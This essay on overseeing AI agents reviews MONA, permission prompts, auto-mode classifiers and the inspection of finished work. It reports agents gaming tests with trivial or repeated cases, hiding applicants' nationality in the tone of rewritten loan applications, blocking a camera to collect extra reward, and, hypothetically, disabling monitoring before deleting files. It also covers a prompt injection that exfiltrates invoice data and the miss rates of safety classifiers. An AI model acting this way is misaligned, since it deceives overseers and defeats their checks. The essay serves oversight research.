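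A critic of Ought's argument replied that people might do better to use their limited time to define outcomes. Developers who know what a system was optimised for, and under which conditions, may be able to predict its failures more easily than those of an equally capable system made of thousands of hand-designed steps. Defining outcomes can also take much less work. If the cloud agent trained on 100,000 simulated months with 50 steps in each, a person who looked at each step for ten seconds would need almost 14,000 hours. In an afternoon, an engineer could write an automatic test that tries to restore every file at the end of the month, and it would catch ways of losing data that no reviewer had thought of.

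Developers can reduce the 14,000 hours by training a model to imitate the reviewer, though it will also imitate the reviewer's mistakes. The restore test avoids this problem but covers only files, so it would not reveal that the agent had ended a contract with a supplier the company will need next year.

### Ouchi's rule

Managers face a similar choice with employees. In *Organizational Control*, Ouchi and Maguire (1975) studied employees at five levels of hierarchy. They found that managers supervised behaviour when they knew how it led to results and could give useful instructions, and measured output when they had to provide legitimate evidence of performance. One form of control did not simply replace the other. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) developed this into a rule that an organisation should supervise behaviour if it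 understands how behaviour produces results, and supervise results if it can measure them. If it can do neither, it has to rely on people who share its values.

The rule fits many AI tasks. A computer can check a formal proof even if nobody knows in advance which steps will lead to one, so developers can reward the result. Engineers understand how deleting a backup causes data loss, but the loss may stay hidden for months, so it makes more sense to judge the deletion. The rule is harder to apply to AI safety research, because people may disagree about which methods work and may not find out for years whether a result was right.

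Ouchi wrote about employees, who also learn to exploit the figures their managers watch. Training is more likely to find such exploits because it tries thousands of strategies and reinforces those that score well. A measure that works for a human team may therefore be too easy for an AI system to game in training.

### MONA

A Google DeepMind team that included Lindner turned approval into a practical training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). It is aimed at reward hacking that takes several steps. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, the cloud agent might change the dashboard so that it no longer reports missing files, and then delete the files.

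Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ, in situation sᵢ, that leads to the highest expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the task. Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Changing the dashboard may earn nothing by itself, but the later terms give the agent credit for the deletions that it makes possible. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

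rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The objective no longer includes any later terms. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

Many developers already reward individual steps, and Lindner notes that this is what people now usually mean by process supervision. But these developers still train the model to maximise the sum of the rewards, so training can favour a step that scores slightly worse if it leads to a much higher score later.

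Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trained to maximise. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the situation that its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that would increase its reward later, but it has an incentive to make its present action look better than it is.

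#### The test-writing experiment

The researchers first tried MONA on a programming task in which the agent helps set the standard for its own work. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads a problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes a program to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

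Another copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they are valid and correct, but it is not told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of tests it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The tests' score counts a tenth as much as the program's.

Suppose that a thorough set of tests earns 0.095 after this weighting and a trivial set earns 0.090. The agent's program would pass 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the pass rate to the reward, so if we ignore the small penalty for length, the thorough tests earn 0.695 and the trivial tests earn 1.090. MONA leaves out the pass rate, so the thorough tests earn more.

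Both agents improved at first, but after 300 to 400 training steps the ordinary agent was writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a text, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and was eight characters shorter than sorting the list. Later in training, it settled on programs that always returned the same value.

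The MONA agent simply sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate tests that neither agent had written. Both agents got the same scores for the same behaviour, so the difference came from whether training also used the program's score to reward the writing of the tests.

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that nothing in MONA pushes the agent towards them, and that the model scoring the tests probably gives varied ones somewhat higher scores even without instructions to do so. The team had not tried scoring the tests only on correctness. The result may therefore be partly due to how the model scored variety and how the agent behaved before training.

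#### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten version alone. In the synthetic applications, income and expenses point to the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality does so every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A separate model penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

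The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering a penalty. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were rejected in the invented data, in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's score dropped sharply. MONA's agent scored roughly 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. If so, a model may learn to conceal its reasons even when nobody penalises it for stating them.

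In the third experiment, an agent plays a game on a four-by-four grid. It is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera then sees the box and ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect two rewards.

| Experiment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Repeats one trivial test; poor programs | Varied tests; better programs |
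| Loan decisions | Scores above 0.4 by using nationality | Scores about 0.4 without it |
| Camera game, neural network | Cheats in 91.5% of games; 7.7% as intended | Cheats in 0%; 99.9% as intended |

The camera game also helps with Filan's question about initial habits. An agent that always cheated at the start learned to stop when trained with MONA. But the approval came from a policy that already played the game perfectly, which is a much better guide than most trainers will have.

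### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan experiment. They had an untrained copy of the model finish each decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten application. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decision.

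The MONA paper ranks possible sources of approval by safety. The safest and most restrictive is an overseer who asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. The paper expects that overseers will often do better to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued, without watching it do so. Overseers could consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might foresee a high score and not care that the agent would get it by cheating. Simulating the results is riskier still. If the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and rewards each step for the outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

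An agent trained on an overseer's foresight can still outperform the overseer. Suppose approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the agent's step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which always picks the best step by this measure earns at least as much reward as the expert would. It can earn more because it uses the expert's judgement to improve every choice, instead of copying the expert's choices, including the poorer ones.

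### What MONA leaves unsolved

A MONA agent can still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than schemes spread over many steps, but this depends on how much an agent can do in one step. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Developers might, for example, judge an agent's approach after an hour of work rather than its results after a day.

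Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An early step of a harmful scheme may look useful and earn approval, or the agent may have learned to favour such schemes in another part of its training. Looking further ahead also doesn't always produce a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and an agent that considers two loses 91.

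MONA also keeps an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer can't understand. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and thought such a program might still become significantly superhuman.

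For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They considered better monitoring sufficient while reward hacking was still easy to detect and its harm limited. They expected this to change as agents became more capable. For example, under ordinary training, an agent that discovers it can make money by sending malicious emails may learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Compressing the code doesn't look useful to an overseer, so MONA would not reward it.

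### A later test with learned approval

In the camera game, the approval came from perfect play. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this approval with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict whether an action belonged to intended play or to cheating. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but played as intended in only 11.9 percent of games.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the best agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of his settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With longer training, his agent might have learned to play the game or to block the camera. Lindner has said the original experiments are also unrealistic, because nobody would build a coding agent that way. He would like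 developers to use MONA while trying to build the best possible agent for a real task.

### What developers reward now

The first large comparisons of process and outcome supervision used school and competition mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two methods led to similar numbers of wrong final answers on simple word problems, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But avoiding bad reasoning behind correct answers required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 percent of problems, compared with 72 percent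 for the model trained on final answers.

The next generation of reasoning models was trained by rewarding results, even though these findings seemed to favour process supervision. The Chinese developer DeepSeek explained why in its 2025 report on its R1 models. It had trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, with no labels for the reasoning, and the model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but found that they were hard to define and check, and that models learned to exploit the reward model that judged them.

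Automatically checking a final answer takes almost no compute, so developers can do it millions of times. Rewarding only the answer also leaves the model free to find methods that nobody would have thought to reward. By Ouchi's rule, developers were right to supervise results in mathematics and much of programming, where they could measure success but did not know which line of thought would lead to it.

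Leading developers publish few details of their current training, but they appear to use a mixture of the two. Lindner said in mid-2025 that reasoning models often receive a reward only at the end. Where no automatic check exists, developers use scores from people or other models, sometimes based on a written specification. Lindner notes that a chatbot trained on ratings of single responses is already close to MONA, because each rating affects only one response. Training is no longer close to MONA when an agent works for hours and its final score is applied to everything it did.

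Developers can combine the two kinds of reward within one task. For the cloud agent, they could measure savings automatically and have people judge only the steps that destroy something. If these are one step in 200, there would be 25,000 of them among the 5 million steps in training. A person could review them in about 70 hours, compared with 14,000 hours for every step. Developers would also have to exclude the month-end saving from the reward for a deletion, because a large enough saving could otherwise outweigh the reviewer's disapproval.

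## Approving each action while the system runs

A permission prompt gives a person a last chance to refuse a command before it runs. At the cloud company, the agent stops, shows the engineer on duty the command to delete a disk, and waits for an answer. Training affects what the agent tends to do and a plan sets out what it intends to do, but the company loses data only when a command like this one runs.

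To run a command, the language model in a coding agent must send a request to the surrounding program, which compares it with the user's settings. The program allows some requests automatically, such as those to read a file, and shows the user the rest. The user can allow the command once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that after a refusal, agents look for another way to complete the task.

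The main argument for approval prompts is that they show the reviewer a specific action. A prompt can show a mistyped disk name, for example, that a review of the plan would miss. The reviewer doesn't have to believe the agent's stated reasons, and refusing the action prevents the harm instead of repairing it. This argument assumes that the reviewer pays attention, can tell what the command will do, and gets few enough requests to consider each one.

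### Whether reviewers pay attention

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of human attention as it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate AI model) allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command.

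Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused to approve the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the human reviewers added almost nothing.

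The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have read less closely than an engineer guarding the company's only customer database would. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which was the same at the start and at the end. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

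The approval rates from real use, 97 percent for permission prompts and 61 percent for plans, don't measure how often reviewers catch errors. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. A high approval rate can also be consistent with good review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of prompts if one command in a hundred were dangerous.

A third comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 or more meant serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

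We can infer little from those percentages about sessions in general. If the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automated ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones, reversing the ranking. People also chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic sells the product that performs best in all of these comparisons, so evidence from other sources is especially useful.

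Independent experiments have found better detection, though it was still far from reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of these. However, the simulation took little more than two minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary work, because testers met a single dangerous command among many harmless ones.

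Developers' own accounts also suggest that they often approve actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long each person had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests.

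Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, and a company would be mistaken to treat it as evidence that its staff trust the agent.

### Whether a person can judge an action in isolation

Even an attentive reviewer may not know what a command does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect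 clear.

A command that is harmless by itself can also do harm because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

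Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
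| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but decisions took about twice as long. The last design added a sentence of explanation, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. People using it approved fewer unsafe requests than people reading the log, although with so few participants the difference could be chance. Neither design worked especially well when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one.

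Someone or something also has to write the explanatory sentence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files went into which others, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on its summaries would get no warning about the rest.

### How often an agent should ask

Better prompts take longer to read, so an agent that uses them can't ask about everything. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They began by watching eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually read through the record from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid that step and everything after it. One participant said they would rather do a task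 themselves than check every step.

Suppose a person has checked the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The model calculates the expected time to finish the task correctly as

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)].

Here c is the time for the check, and the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. D is the time to find the mistake, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time to redo steps m to j. V is the shortest expected time for the remaining work. A computer finds the best schedule by working backwards from the final check.

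For example, an agent might have ten steps to carry out, each with a 90 percent chance of success. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step to find a mistake takes 5, and redoing a step takes 20. The user could check only at the end or also halfway. If the first mistake is in steps 1 to 5 (a 41 percent chance), the halfway check saves redoing five steps, or 100 seconds. If it is in steps 6 to 10 (a 24 percent chance), the check saves inspecting the first five steps, or 25 seconds. Ignoring any second mistake, the halfway check saves an average of 41 + 6 seconds and takes 10, for a net saving of about 37 seconds. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, the same check adds about 4 seconds on average.

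In the main test, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They worked once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end of each kind of task. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. It cut the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and by almost nothing when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent longer.

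Zhou and colleagues did not compare their schedule with approval of every step in a test with people. Nearly all of the trials contained a mistake, which favours checking, and the agents were less reliable than the best current ones. A more fundamental limit is that the model includes only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so it would allow a reliable agent to delete the customer records without asking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

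### Watching and interrupting

Many users follow no schedule and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of the agent's turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users.

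Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. New users have less need to interrupt because they can object when a prompt appears. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, and the study doesn't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

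The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar answers. Sixty-five percent stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky command. Interrupting seems to be a good way to steer long tasks, but it offers much less protection against a single deletion, which may be complete before the person watching has read the command.

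Watching an agent also changes what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent Operator on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent and could pause them, or skip a task to show that they disagreed with the agent.

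Supervised agents avoided more of the traps than people working alone did. The avoidance rate rose for 10 of the 16 designs, stayed at 100 percent for four and fell for two. It rose from 33 to 80 percent for boxes ticked in advance, but fell from 40 to 25 percent for pages that forced users to register. Each figure comes from only about 11 people. Some of the improvement may also be due to Operator, which had resisted manipulation best among six agents in an earlier test.

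Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, and several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. But participants almost always examined the agent's work when it asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. This is some evidence that people respond well to a few prompts about decisions that obviously matter.

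*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. Someone who only approves an agent's commands gets less practice at the work, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success in training. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken supervision further.

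The paper recommends that reviewers rotate between tasks, regularly do the work without AI and sometimes record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Anyone who benefits from an approval should not give it. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The paper acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results to judge staff.

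Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine's users evaluate results, whereas an agent's users have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI. Even without that evidence, the case for planting errors to test reviewers is strong, because a company that never does so can't know whether they detect 60 percent of dangerous commands or 5 percent.

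### Reserving prompts for irreversible actions

In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its developer interface were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. If the cloud agent takes 1,000 actions and asks only about the irreversible ones, the engineer gets about eight requests. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take 24 minutes and cost $40. Approving all 1,000 at ten seconds each would take almost three hours and cost about $280.

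Whether the check is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose a deletion has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying records worth $50,000, an expected loss of $50. A three-minute check costs $5, so it pays for itself if the reviewer would catch more than 10 percent of such mistakes. The testers' average of 13.6 percent would barely justify the expense, and their rate of 5 percent late in a session would not.

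Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and passed the rest to the user. This group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but approved 46 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every prompt. The session was probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day. The result suggests that prompts also need to explain what is at stake.

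Supervision also requires identifying which actions are irreversible, and this may not be clear from the wording of a command. Overwriting a file, for example, is harmless if a saved copy exists. Anthropic's classifier now checks for unsaved changes before it allows a command that could discard them, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action. Yan built a model that sorts tools by their consequences and simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked.

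The company can avoid some of these judgements by making more actions reversible. For example, if the cloud provider kept deleted disks for 30 days, the agent would need approval only to erase one permanently. For minor reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, they called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of their answers.

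### What people still supervise when a classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a classifier replaces most approval prompts. Claude Code allows file reading and edits within the project without review and sends riskier actions to the classifier. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first one blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person decides.

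In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's consent. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, and the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

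In a test Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only about 0.09 percent succeeded without the classifier, so the test shows little about how well the classifier works. Yan also cites an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

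Anthropic describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with testers who mostly clicked through, not with an engineer who knows the system and has three minutes to review each deletion.

When the classifier decides, people supervise mainly by writing its rules. Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, and users can add their own, including bans that the classifier may never override. If a rule is precise, such as a ban on deleting any disk that has no copy, a person has made the decision and the software only applies it, as when an engineer sets the limits on a fuel-injection pump. But a vague rule, such as a ban on exceeding the user's request, requires the classifier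 to decide what the user meant, so the person supervises only by choosing to rely on the classifier.

Writing good rules is difficult. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They blocked about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 percent among people who had decided on every action, though they felt just as much in control. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The four categories were broad, and narrower rules might have worked better.

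Developers often write rules that are too permissive. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is running. Users who never change the other settings rely on the judgement of Anthropic's engineers, who don't know, for example, which server at the user's company closes the accounts.

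Somebody therefore has to check what the classifier allows, but only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them. The cloud company could plant a few dangerous commands in a test environment each month and read a selection of real decisions. A random selection would contain few dangerous actions, so the engineer should choose the actions that the company can't reverse. If the agent takes 5,000 actions a week and 0.8 percent are irreversible, the engineer would have 40 to read, which would take 40 minutes at a minute each. The review would come too late to save a deleted disk, but the engineer could change the rule that allowed the deletion.

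## Inspecting finished work

When an agent reports that a task is complete, a person can examine the work before accepting it. The reviewer may look only at the result, such as a report, a program or a lower cloud bill, or may also read the record of how the agent produced it. A rejection affects only that piece of work, whereas outcome supervision in training changes the model itself.

### The case for waiting until the end

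One inspection can replace hundreds of permission prompts, and the person is free to do something else while the agent runs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Eight wanted to leave it running and review the result later.

The reviewer can also test finished work instead of predicting how well it will turn out. Experts tend to overrate research ideas that nobody has tried, but anyone with a finished program can run it. The reviewer also judges the result, which is what the user wanted. The manager cares about the bill and the company's data, not the order of the agent's commands, and so has no reason to reject a good method because it looks strange.

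This argument assumes that errors show in the result, that checking the work is easier than doing it, and that people can still undo any damage they find.

### Whether errors show in the result

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

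In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 cases of silent defects and traced how far each participant got.

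| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects in other ways, bringing the total repaired to 28, or 39 percent. Most failures came from poor choices about what to check. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they had evidence of the defect but misread it.

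Participants were usually confident in solutions that still contained the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer would learn little about the quality of a review by counting clicks.

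Participants repaired 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions did. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. This supports planting errors and telling reviewers what they missed. The benefit may fade quickly. People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

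The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, and at least one participant admitted trying less hard because nothing was at stake. The overall rate of 39 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a professional reviewer would catch defects in real code. The more informative finding is that almost everyone checked something and most still missed the defect.

### Whether a record of the work helps

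A record of the agent's steps could reveal errors that don't show in the result. Magentic-UI keeps a detailed record, with explanations and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use it, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got the right figure. Many participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive, and it was not always accurate. One participant believed an entry that listed three items as added to the basket when the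 agent had added two.

The second study compared three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the paragraph and 65 percent with the list. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the aquarium's website, collected the prices and added them up, without showing that one of the prices was a guess.

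In the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Average accuracy was 73 percent with the original display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

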